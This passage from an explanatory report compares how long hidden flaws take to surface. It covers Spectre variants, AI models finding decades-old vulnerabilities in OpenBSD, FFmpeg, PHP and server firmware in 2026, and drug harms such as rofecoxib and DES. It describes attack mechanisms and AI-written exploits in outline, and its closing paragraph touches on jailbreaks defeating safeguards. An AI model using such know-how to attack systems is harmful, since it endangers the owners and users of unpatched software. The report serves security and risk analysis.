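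Randal explains that Spectre has so many variants because an attacker can potentially pair any part of the processor that makes predictions with any shared part that keeps a trace. Ten of each would give 100 combinations to check.

### What did the fixes cost?

Meltdown was easier to fix than Spectre because KAISER already existed. KAISER removes the kernel's memory from the addresses that an ordinary program can use, so Meltdown can't read it. But it doesn't protect against Spectre, because Spectre makes the victim's program read its own memory.

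One defence against Spectre is to follow a check with an instruction that stops the processor from guessing past it. Kocher and colleagues warned that doing this after every decision would make programs much slower, and that developers would have to rebuild existing software. They called all software fixes "stop-gap measures". *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes another defence, in which browser makers made the clocks available to web pages less precise because the attack depends on accurate timing.

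In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) measured how much the defences slowed several generations of processors. On tests that constantly call on the operating system, the slowdown fell from more than 30% on older chips to less than 3% on newer ones. Chip makers had fixed Meltdown and some related flaws in the hardware, so the newer chips no longer needed the slowest software workarounds. For JavaScript in a web browser, the slowdown stayed at about 20%, because even the newest processors were still vulnerable to the attacks those defences block. A few calculation-heavy programs showed no significant slowdown.

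These figures cover only the defences that people used, and full protection would slow computers further. Engineers proposing a different defence for Linux told the Linux Plumbers Conference, in *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), that complete protection against many of these attacks would require repeatedly emptying several of the processor's internal stores and pausing neighbouring cores. They called the resulting slowdown unacceptable in realistic conditions. Randal likewise argues that the common defences, even combined, stop only a small subset of the variants.

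Replacing every vulnerable processor wasn't practical either. Behrens expected chips from 2017 and earlier to stay in use for years, and designed an operating system that removes up to half of the slowdown that security fixes cause on them. Owners of these chips still have to accept some loss of speed or leave known flaws unpatched.

### New variants in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still finding ways around the defences. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that crosses the processor's security boundaries with every Spectre defence switched on.

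In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT published an attack called TONTOU. Many defences erase or isolate the processor's record of past decisions so that an attacker can't influence its next guess. *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (Gordon, 2026) explains that there is always a short gap before the processor makes that guess. On AMD chips, the gap is only two instructions long. Trujillo and Yan set a timer to interrupt the processor during the gap, and handling the interruption refilled the record with misleading entries. In half of their attempts on an AMD machine running up-to-date Linux, they copied the file that holds the scrambled administrator password. On Intel chips, a hardware defence withstood the attack on one generation and failed on another. AMD issued a fix and Intel paid the researchers a bounty, according to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs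 contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026).

A month later, *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the Amsterdam research group VUSec, showed that a processor can keep its predictions about a piece of code after a program deletes that code, and then apply them to new code in the same place. The group used this to steal a scrambled administrator password from a modern Intel machine. The chip makers replied that software developers should fix the problem with tools the processors already have, and Linux developers did so.

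Both attacks are slow. TONTOU read about five bytes (characters) per second and Branch Target Reuse eight, although a password takes up little space. The attacker must also run a program on the victim's machine, so the risk is greatest for cloud servers and browsers, which routinely run code from strangers. Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) predicted worse attacks that would change or delete data, but these two only read data.

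Newer processors have the same kind of flaw. Apple's M2 and M3 chips, released years after Spectre, also guess the values of data, and *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* cites attacks that used this to read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome. In August 2026, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* reported that all the major Spectre variants work on processors from SiFive and T-Head. These processors use RISC-V, a different instruction set from Intel's and ARM's, and software defences developed for older designs can't simply be carried over.

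## Is AI bringing old software flaws to light sooner?

People found Heartbleed and Spectre, but in 2026 AI models began to find flaws that had been hidden for as long or longer. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old became several times more common that year. It is too early to tell whether old flaws are running out. Software maintainers haven't yet fixed most of the flaws that AI companies have reported to them in bulk.

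### What AI systems found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers instead of the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how they used it to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. The team ran many copies at once and assigned each a different file, because the copies might otherwise have found the same bug hundreds of times. Another copy then checked each report and discarded trivial ones.

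The oldest flaw they found was the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD mentioned earlier. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The faulty code keeps track of which parts of a transmission have arrived, and it contained two mistakes:

- It checked the end of each range of data that the other computer reported receiving, but not the start. This was normally harmless.
- It could write to a list entry that no longer existed, but only if one number was both below a certain value and above a larger one.

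An attacker could meet the second condition, though it looks impossible, because these numbers wrap around to zero after about four billion, like a car's odometer. The start value was unchecked, so the attacker could choose one that made both comparisons true. A reviewer who noticed only one of the mistakes could reasonably have dismissed it.

The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The full set of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings, so the average was a few hundred dollars per finding.

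The team's several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several flaws. One was 16 years old, or 23 counting from the underlying mistake, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code.

Carlini also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to search Linux for flaws. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that he found several that attackers could exploit over the network, a type he had never found before.

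Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that in October researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites, partly with the help of an OpenAI model. Both flaws had existed for decades, and either could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Officials in several countries told website owners to install the patch or consider going offline, and Wikipedia temporarily shut down some services. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, reports that details leaked and attempted attacks surged.

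Famous cases like these don't show how often AI is wrong. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April, when Anthropic had published no false-alarm rate for Mythos Preview's unfiltered output. *SoK*, the survey of AI's abilities in vulnerability research, now gives a partial answer. It reports that independent firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6%.

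### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

Firmware is the first software to run when a computer starts. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, an open-source project run by TianoCore. One part of EDK II lets a machine load its operating system over the network instead of from its own disk, which helps companies set up many servers at once.

A faulty length calculation entered this part of the code in April 2008. It lets an attacker who can reach a machine while it starts over the network overflow a fixed area of its memory. The overflow always stops the machine from starting, and an attacker who knows the exact firmware version can also use it to run code before the operating system loads. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

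Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that the flaw survived even though maintainers revised the code four times, auditors reviewed it and fuzzing projects targeted it. In January 2024 the security firm Quarkslab disclosed nine other flaws in the same networking package after what it called a "cursory inspection", according to SecurityWeek. That should have prompted a more thorough search, but the package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

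Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a report, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The team then showed how serious the flaw was by starting an unapproved operating system on a test machine while Secure Boot, the feature that should prevent this, was switched on.

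An unreleased Anthropic model independently found the same flaw in early September, working from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked and sent to the maintainers.

TianoCore added a fix to the source code on 15 October and published its advisory a week later. Early news reports said the flaw was 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when the faulty calculation spread to newer networking code.

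Before the source fix could protect a server, the manufacturer had to build it into new firmware for that model, and the owner had to install it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) gives dates of 11 to 13 November for the corrected firmware from HPE, a large server maker. On 30 November, Anthropic warned in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could still take months to reach machines in use.

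Meanwhile, news of the flaw had leaked. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) mentions reports of attack code in three public repositories by 2 December, but none of real attacks.

### How likely is a second discovery?

Anthropic's discovery of the EDK II flaw was a rediscovery, meaning that Anthropic independently found a flaw someone else already knew about. Heartbleed and Meltdown are earlier examples. While a finder keeps a flaw secret and the maker prepares a patch, users are safe only if no attacker rediscovers it.

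Such rediscoveries used to seem unlikely. In 2017 RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, according to *SoK*. At that rate, a given flaw has a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered during the usual 90-day wait for a patch. The chance is about 2% over four months, roughly the time between Google's discovery of the EDK II flaw and Anthropic's.

RAND's figure depends on how many capable people were searching at the time. If ten times as many people searched independently with the same skill, the chance of rediscovery would rise to about 13% in 90 days and 44% in a year. The number of searchers is growing. Public vulnerability records from January to October 2026 credited 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations that had never received one before.

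Rediscovery is even more likely if the searchers use similar models, because such models tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two teams each find ten. If all the flaws are equally easy to find, the teams will have one flaw in common on average. But if both teams use models that can find only the same 20 flaws, they will have five in common on average, which is half of what each team finds.

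This overlap can also make a program look safer than it is. A standard estimate of the total number of flaws multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the overlap. In the second case this gives 10 × 10 / 5, or 20 flaws, and misses the 80 that neither model can find.

Some recent evidence suggests that different people now find the same flaw more often. Three parties reported one of the PHP flaws within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This is weaker evidence, because Aisle knew which flaws to look for.

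RAND's 5.7% is therefore probably too low for flaws that current models can find. But these cases can't provide a new yearly rate, because a flaw usually makes news only when two companies find it.

### What a surge in searching does to the data

AI could raise the average age of newly found flaws before lowering it, as researchers expected fuzzing to do. The average would rise only if AI also finds flaws that people had been missing.

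Suppose programmers have added 25 flaws a year to a program for 20 years. Each year, 20 of the new flaws are easy ones, which people find after two years on average, and five are hard ones, which people never find. The program now has about 40 hidden easy flaws and 100 hidden hard ones, and the hard ones are ten years old on average. AI then starts finding both kinds at the same constant rate, at which it would take one year on average to find a given flaw.

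| Year | Flaws found | Average age when found (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year before AI | 20 | 2.0 |
| First year with AI | 98 | 7.4 |
| Second | 52 | 6.0 |
| Third | 35 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 26 | 1.6 |

In the first year, the average age of reported flaws more than triples and the number of reports almost quintuples. Someone who saw only these figures might mistake them for a sudden decline in the software's quality. By the fifth year, AI has found nearly all the old flaws, and most new reports concern recent mistakes.

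The real data for 2026 look like the start of this process. *SoK* counted severe flaws at least ten years old among those whose code it could date. Between July and October 2026, the monthly number was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level.

Most of that increase came from a general rise in reports, though. The number of public vulnerability records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Among records where the flaw's age is known, the share of old flaws grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2 to 3% of records.

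It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so the true share must be higher.

There is no sign yet that the flaws are running out. The monthly number of records nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026. In the example above, reports start to fall in the second year, but only because the search effort stays constant after AI arrives. In 2026 the number of searchers was growing and the models were improving, so reports could keep rising even if each flaw was becoming harder to find. A better test of whether flaws are running out would be to have the same model search the same program again, on the same budget, after developers have fixed the flaws it found the first time.

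Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code. That may be true for one generation of models, but a stronger model could find flaws that the previous one missed, just as each new fuzzing technique found flaws that earlier ones had missed. Schneier and Lie also expect models to do worst on software unlike their training data, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. Old flaws in such software could stay hidden long after those in popular open-source code have surfaced.

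### How fast do these abilities reach attackers?

According to *SoK*, an AI system first found real flaws without human help, and about as reliably as an expert, in August 2025. A system that anyone could sign up for followed about nine months later, and one built on an open-weight model after about 14 months. The true delays may be shorter, because these dates mark the first documented use. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed models after about eight months.

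The gap can be even smaller for a particular skill. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested both models on known flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 produced a complete working attack in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

Restricting the strongest models therefore gives defenders a head start of some months. They may need all of that time, because a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

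So far, the public record doesn't show attackers moving faster. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Among those listed within 90 days of publication, the median flaw was listed two to five days after publication in every year since 2022. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were on the list by the day of publication. The 2026 figures cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before the release of GLM 5.3 and the attacks on PHP, so they are little evidence of what attackers can do with the newest open-weight models.

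According to the security company Mandiant, the first attack seen on a flaw in 2018 and 2019 came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the gap had shrunk to 5 days, and the estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days. The negative figure means that attacks began a week before the patch, on average. But most of the drop happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

In laboratory tests, Mythos Preview used public patches to write attacks on flaws in browser engines within hours, which suggests that attackers could move much faster than they have so far. Either attackers aren't yet using such tools widely, or they use them in ways that CISA's list doesn't capture.

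### Do defenders gain, or do findings outrun fixes?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run, though they accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while. They point out that fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but are now a central part of software defence. Developers can also use AI to search new code for flaws before they release it.

The evidence for this optimism is strongest where the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it. In 2026 the number of vulnerability records that makers issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while records from third parties rose 1.6 times. Google's Chrome team took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws from reports that credited an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for all outside reports.

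A much smaller share of flaws gets fixed when AI companies send large numbers of reports to outside maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By early November 2026, maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly, or 5%. They had fixed 25% of another 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first. By contrast, they had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws, or 94%, reported by Big Sleep, a Google project that sends a small number of selected reports.

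These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because maintainers have had little time to address the latest reports, and the programs cover different software and flaws of different severity. But repair rates for bulk reports were already low before this technology. From 2019 to 2023, Linux developers fixed within 90 days only 26% of the bugs reported by an automated fuzzing service.

A steady median time from report to fix can hide a growing backlog of unfixed reports, because it includes only flaws that software makers have fixed. In a sample of reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to software makers, the median has stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. An average discovery time calculated only from flaws that people have found has the same weakness.

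The optimists are probably right about browsers and other software whose owners can search the code, fix it and update users automatically. Their case is weaker for code like EDK II's networking package, which had no maintainer and reaches users through many manufacturers. Anthropic's report included a tested fix, which saved the maintainers work, but server owners still had to wait for new firmware.

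## How long do a drug's harms take to come to light?

Between a quarter and a third of new drugs in the US get a serious new safety warning or leave the market within about a dozen years of approval. In one large group of drugs, half of the first warnings and withdrawals came within 4.2 years of approval. Some harms take decades to appear, and one appeared only in the children of women who took the drug.

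Drug researchers have an advantage over people who study software flaws because regulators publish a list of every drug they approve. A study can therefore include drugs with no known problem and allow for harms that may still be hidden. But most of these studies count a harm as discovered only when the regulator or manufacturer acts, which may be years after somebody first suspected it.

### What approval trials can miss

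The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually bases a drug's approval on trials that compare it with a placebo or another treatment. Most of these trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. The BMJ reports that most approval trials of drugs for chronic diseases lasted less than a year, though patients may take these drugs for the rest of their lives. There can be much less evidence for "breakthrough" drugs, which the FDA reviews faster because they may be a big improvement on existing treatments. MDedge reports that 46 such products had a median of one main trial and 222 patients per approved use.

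Suppose a trial gives 500 patients a drug and another 500 a placebo for six months. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that nobody in the trial will have it. (By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, seeing no cases among 500 patients rules out only risks above about 6 in 1,000.)

A trial can also miss a common harm. If 1% of these patients would have a heart attack each year anyway and the drug doubles that risk, the researchers should expect about five heart attacks in the drug group and two or three in the placebo group. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the harm takes two years to develop, the trial will end before it appears.

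Trials also leave out many of the people who later take the drug. The trials of rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, included few patients with heart, circulation or kidney disease. Yet 68.8% of Western Australians aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines in 2000 also took medicines for heart and circulatory disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data to reduce the risk of adverse events*.

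### How surveillance works after approval

Post-market surveillance is the organised search for harms once a drug is on sale. The traditional method is voluntary reporting, in which a doctor or patient who suspects that a drug caused an illness tells the regulator. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach the FDA's reporting system.

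Voluntary reports work best when an unusual illness follows soon after the first dose. They work badly for common or delayed illnesses, because a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller when a 74-year-old patient has a heart attack.

Health records and insurance claims list prescriptions and diagnoses whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. Researchers can use them to check whether people taking a drug have more heart attacks than similar people who aren't. In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required the FDA to build a national system for such checks. The agency launched it as the Sentinel Initiative the next year, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*.

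The FDA can also require a manufacturer to do further studies after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs the agency approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one such requirement.

Surveillance can still reveal new information about very old medicines. Doctors have prescribed opioids for generations, but according to the FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence*, observational studies of long-term use led the agency to issue a safety communication in July 2025 and update the labels that December.

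### How many drugs turn out to have a new serious risk?

Downing, Ross and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of them were withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest label warning) or were the subject of an FDA safety communication. Fricker reports that the first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

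Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, tracked safety actions taken after approval for 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, 23.2% of the drugs had had at least one. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, 14.5% of all 560 had boxed warnings, 13.8% had safety communications, and 1.4% left the market for safety reasons.

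The drop from 32% to 23.2% doesn't show that drugs have become safer. The larger study combines drugs that had been on sale for almost 24 years with others on sale for only five, and counts both as unaffected if they had no event yet. But unequal follow-up can't be the whole explanation, because median follow-up was about 12 years in both studies. If the two teams counted events the same way, only about 59 (17%) of the 338 drugs new to the larger study had an event. Those drugs may be safer, their harms may still be hidden, or the FDA may have become less inclined to issue warnings.

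The share also depends on which warnings are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* included ordinary label warnings and found that 69.2% of 52 cancer drugs had some safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Only 11.5% had a new boxed warning.

#### Longer records

Lasser and colleagues studied 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10.2%) had a new boxed warning or had left the market. Many of the drugs were only a few years old, so the researchers used a survival curve to estimate the chance of a warning or withdrawal over 25 years, which came to 20%.

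Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, but half of all the changes, including boxed warnings, came within seven. A later study by some of the same researchers covered another decade of records. Half of its boxed warnings came after more than 12 years on the market, according to PharmaTimes, and at least one withdrawal came as late as 30 years. As with the software flaws, the typical discovery time is longer when a study covers more years.

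Lasser and colleagues also noticed that a warning on one drug's label wasn't always added to the labels of similar drugs. Stopping a beta-blocker suddenly can worsen heart disease. Timolol's label got a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol's in 1985 and atenolol's in 1987. Three other beta-blockers still had no such warning when the study ended. By contrast, after Spectre, researchers quickly looked for the same weakness in other companies' chips.

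Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked back at drugs that had been withdrawn somewhere in the world, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. They recorded the dates of the first published report of the harm and the first withdrawal.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
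| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

These withdrawals took much longer than the ones in Lasser and colleagues' US study. One reason is that the worldwide list includes many old products, some from before modern approval trials, while the US study covers only 16 withdrawals of drugs approved since 1975.

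Onakpoya and colleagues found that the first report of harm came sooner after launch for newer drugs, which they largely credit to better surveillance. They may be right, but right truncation would produce the same trend, because a drug launched in 2005 could be on their list of withdrawn drugs only if it left the market within about eight years, whereas a drug from 1965 had almost half a century. They also found that an earlier first report didn't lead to a faster withdrawal.

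The date of withdrawal depends on the country. Of the 462 withdrawn products, only 43 left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in a single country. For 71% of the products, the best evidence before the first withdrawal came from case reports, which describe individual patients without a proper comparison group.

### Did the 2007 reform help?

The 2007 act gave the FDA stronger powers to require studies and order label changes. Doernberg and colleagues compared 164 drugs approved before those powers took effect in March 2008 with 396 approved afterwards. After allowing for differences between the drugs, they estimated that the time to the first safety action was 60% shorter for the later group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the uncertainty range ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so a large improvement is still possible.

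Among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, but part of this drop does not reflect faster action. About 11% of the later drugs had an action within 2.5 years, while the earlier drugs took 3.1 years to reach nearly the same share. That is a gain of about seven months, compared with 16 months for the medians. The medians differ by more because few of the later drugs had their first action between 2.5 and five years. Either the later drugs had fewer harms that took years to appear, or nobody had noticed those harms yet.

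The gain may also come from faster label changes. Before the act, the FDA had to negotiate these changes with the manufacturer and couldn't impose them. The act set deadlines for the talks and let the agency order a change if the talks failed. This would shorten the time between discovering a harm and warning about it, even if discovery took as long as before. AJMC notes that the study wasn't designed to establish what caused the difference.

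### Why rare-disease drugs take longer

Among drugs approved since late 2013 in the study by Doernberg and colleagues, those for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to get their first safety action. The estimate is rough, with a range from 2.4 to 28 times. The researchers offer the plausible explanation that few people take these drugs.

A drug's harms can take longer to come to light when fewer people take it. Suppose two drugs each cause liver failure in one user in 10,000 per year, doctors report a tenth of the cases, and the regulator starts to investigate after three reports. If the first drug has a million users, it causes 100 cases and ten reports a year, so the investigation starts after about four months. If the second has 5,000 users, it causes one case every two years and one report every 20 years, so the investigation starts after about 60 years.

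A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a rarely used drug. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that label changes for severe harms were uncommon among US rare-disease drugs between 1999 and 2018. The drugs may be fairly safe, or too few people may have taken them for severe harms to show up.

Breakthrough drugs, by contrast, had their first safety action in about a tenth of the time. The FDA approves some of them on limited evidence, so more of their harms remain to be found after approval. Drugs with a required study had their first action in about a third of the time. It's hard to know whether the studies revealed the harms or the FDA required studies of drugs it was already worried about.

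### Rofecoxib: when was the danger clear?

Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes and can damage the stomach. Merck designed rofecoxib to avoid this damage by blocking only one of those enzymes.

A large trial called VIGOR tested whether rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. In the trial, 4,047 patients took rofecoxib and 4,029 took naproxen. Merck submitted the results to the FDA in June 2000. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that about 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Karha and Topol (2004) report that the risk of a broader group of heart and circulatory problems was 2.38 times as high with rofecoxib.

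VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. The second explanation was reasonable because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, and most people accepted it. Rofecoxib's FDA-approved label didn't warn about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

Rofecoxib stayed on sale until a trial called APPROVe compared it with a placebo in 2,587 patients to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. The trial stopped early because patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then about 80 million people had taken it.

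#### What the earlier data showed

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined trials of rofecoxib in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, 52 heart attacks had occurred among 20,742 patients, and the risk with rofecoxib was 2.3 times as high as with the alternatives. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.2 to 4.3. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

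They also tested whether naproxen had protected patients. Across 11 observational studies, people taking naproxen had about 14% fewer heart attacks. An effect of that size would make a harmless drug look only 1.16 times as risky as naproxen, so it couldn't explain the VIGOR result.

However, most of the evidence in their analysis came from comparisons with naproxen, which was a weakness. In the placebo comparisons alone, the risk was 1.04 times as high, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1, too wide to confirm the danger or rule it out.

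Five years later, Ross and colleagues examined the placebo question using data Merck had never published. They pooled 30 trials and calculated the risk of death or a blood-clot event, such as a heart attack, at successive dates (Medical Xpress, 2009).

| Data up to | Risk compared with placebo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 times | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 times | 1.00 to 1.96 |
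| April 2002 | 1.39 times | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 times | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The analysis by Ross and colleagues contradicts the testimony of Merck's chief executive, who told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the combined placebo trials had shown no difference in heart risk until APPROVe. Merck said the analysis used flawed methods. All the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*. But outsiders couldn't have done the analysis earlier, because 36% of the patients in the placebo trials before APPROVe were in unpublished trials that came to light only through the lawsuits.

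How long a harm takes to come to light depends on how much evidence a decision requires. By the end of 2000, there was enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure heart risk. The comparison with a placebo was still borderline in June 2001, especially since repeatedly checking the data raises the chance of a false alarm, but by April 2002 it was hard to dismiss. Counting from launch, the first strong signal took about one year, convincing evidence about three, and withdrawal more than five.

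#### Could health records have shown it sooner?

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) examined British medical records from the years when rofecoxib was on sale. They found 3,218 users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They checked whether each patient was taking the drug in the three months before the event and in earlier three-month periods. Because they compared each patient only with themselves, differences between patients, such as sex or family history, couldn't distort the result.

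This method would have shown a raised risk two years after launch, in 2001. A second method, which compared these patients with other rofecoxib users of the same age and sex, would have taken three years. The estimated increase in risk was 83% with the first method and 18% with the second. The first estimate may be too high, because patients were more likely to be taking a newly launched drug in recent months than in earlier ones, whatever its effects.

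The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to look for. A regulator in 2001 would have had to check thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses, and some would have looked dangerous by chance.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that rofecoxib could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They applied the rate in APPROVe, 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients, to all 80 million users. That estimate is probably far too high, since many people took the drug for much less time than the patients in the three-year trial. But even a tenth of it would be 130,000 cases, so a delay of two or three years mattered a great deal.

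### Diethylstilbestrol: harm in the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone estrogen, first made in 1938. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for about three decades because they thought that a lack of estrogen caused some miscarriages. In the early 1950s, four clinical trials found no evidence that it worked, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011). Doctors continued to prescribe it after that, though less often.

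In the late 1960s, doctors at a Boston hospital saw several young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix. "None of us had heard of it in young people," one of them, Arthur Herbst, recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. The doctors talked to the patients' mothers and found that the cancer was strongly linked to the mothers' use of the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy. Their paper of April 1971 described eight patients aged 15 to 22. Later that year the FDA told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women, though some doctors in Europe continued to do so until 1978, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*.

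Eight patients were enough to reveal the harm because the cancer was almost unknown at that age. It affected about one in 1,000 of the exposed daughters, 40 times the usual risk. Other harms were far more common but harder to recognise. By age 45, 33% of the exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of other women, and 53% had given birth prematurely, compared with 18%. A doctor treating one of these daughters had no obvious reason to ask what her mother had taken decades before. Researchers had to follow large groups of exposed and unexposed women to measure the difference.

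Closer monitoring of the pregnant women wouldn't have revealed the cancer, because it appeared in their daughters years later. A girl exposed in 1940 turned 15 in 1955, so the link could hardly have come to light much before then. But doctors had another reason to stop prescribing the drug by 1953, when, according to CDC's *DES*, published evidence showed that it didn't prevent miscarriages. If they had acted on that evidence, they would have prevented 18 years of exposure to a drug with no benefit.

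An estimated 5 to 10 million American mothers and children were exposed to DES. After 1971, doctors searched old records to warn them, but many never learned of the risk, and no medical test can detect past exposure. Researchers are still measuring the harm. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) counted 112 cases of the cancer at ages 60 to 64 among women born in the DES years, compared with the 62 they expected. They knew when the women were born but not who had been exposed, so the true effect on the exposed women could be larger. Studies of the grandchildren have found hints of harm, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

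### Where the comparison with software and AI fails

A harmful drug injures a certain share of its users whether or not anyone is looking for harm, and each injury is a chance to notice the problem. Ten times as many users will therefore produce about ten times as many cases. Many software flaws and AI jailbreaks, by contrast, harm nobody until somebody looks for them, so millions of ordinary users may never reveal them.

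When a company hides a drug's risk, patients go on taking the drug unaware of the risk. Publishing that risk doesn't help anyone cause more harm, whereas publishing an unpatched software flaw can help attackers.

Drugs come in standard doses. Patients in the rofecoxib trials took 12.5, 25 or 50 milligrams a day, so researchers could pool dozens of trials and apply the result to future patients. Users of an AI model can type almost anything, including text nobody has tried before. Even a million harmless conversations, though good evidence about the next ordinary one, are poor evidence about an input designed to defeat the safeguards.

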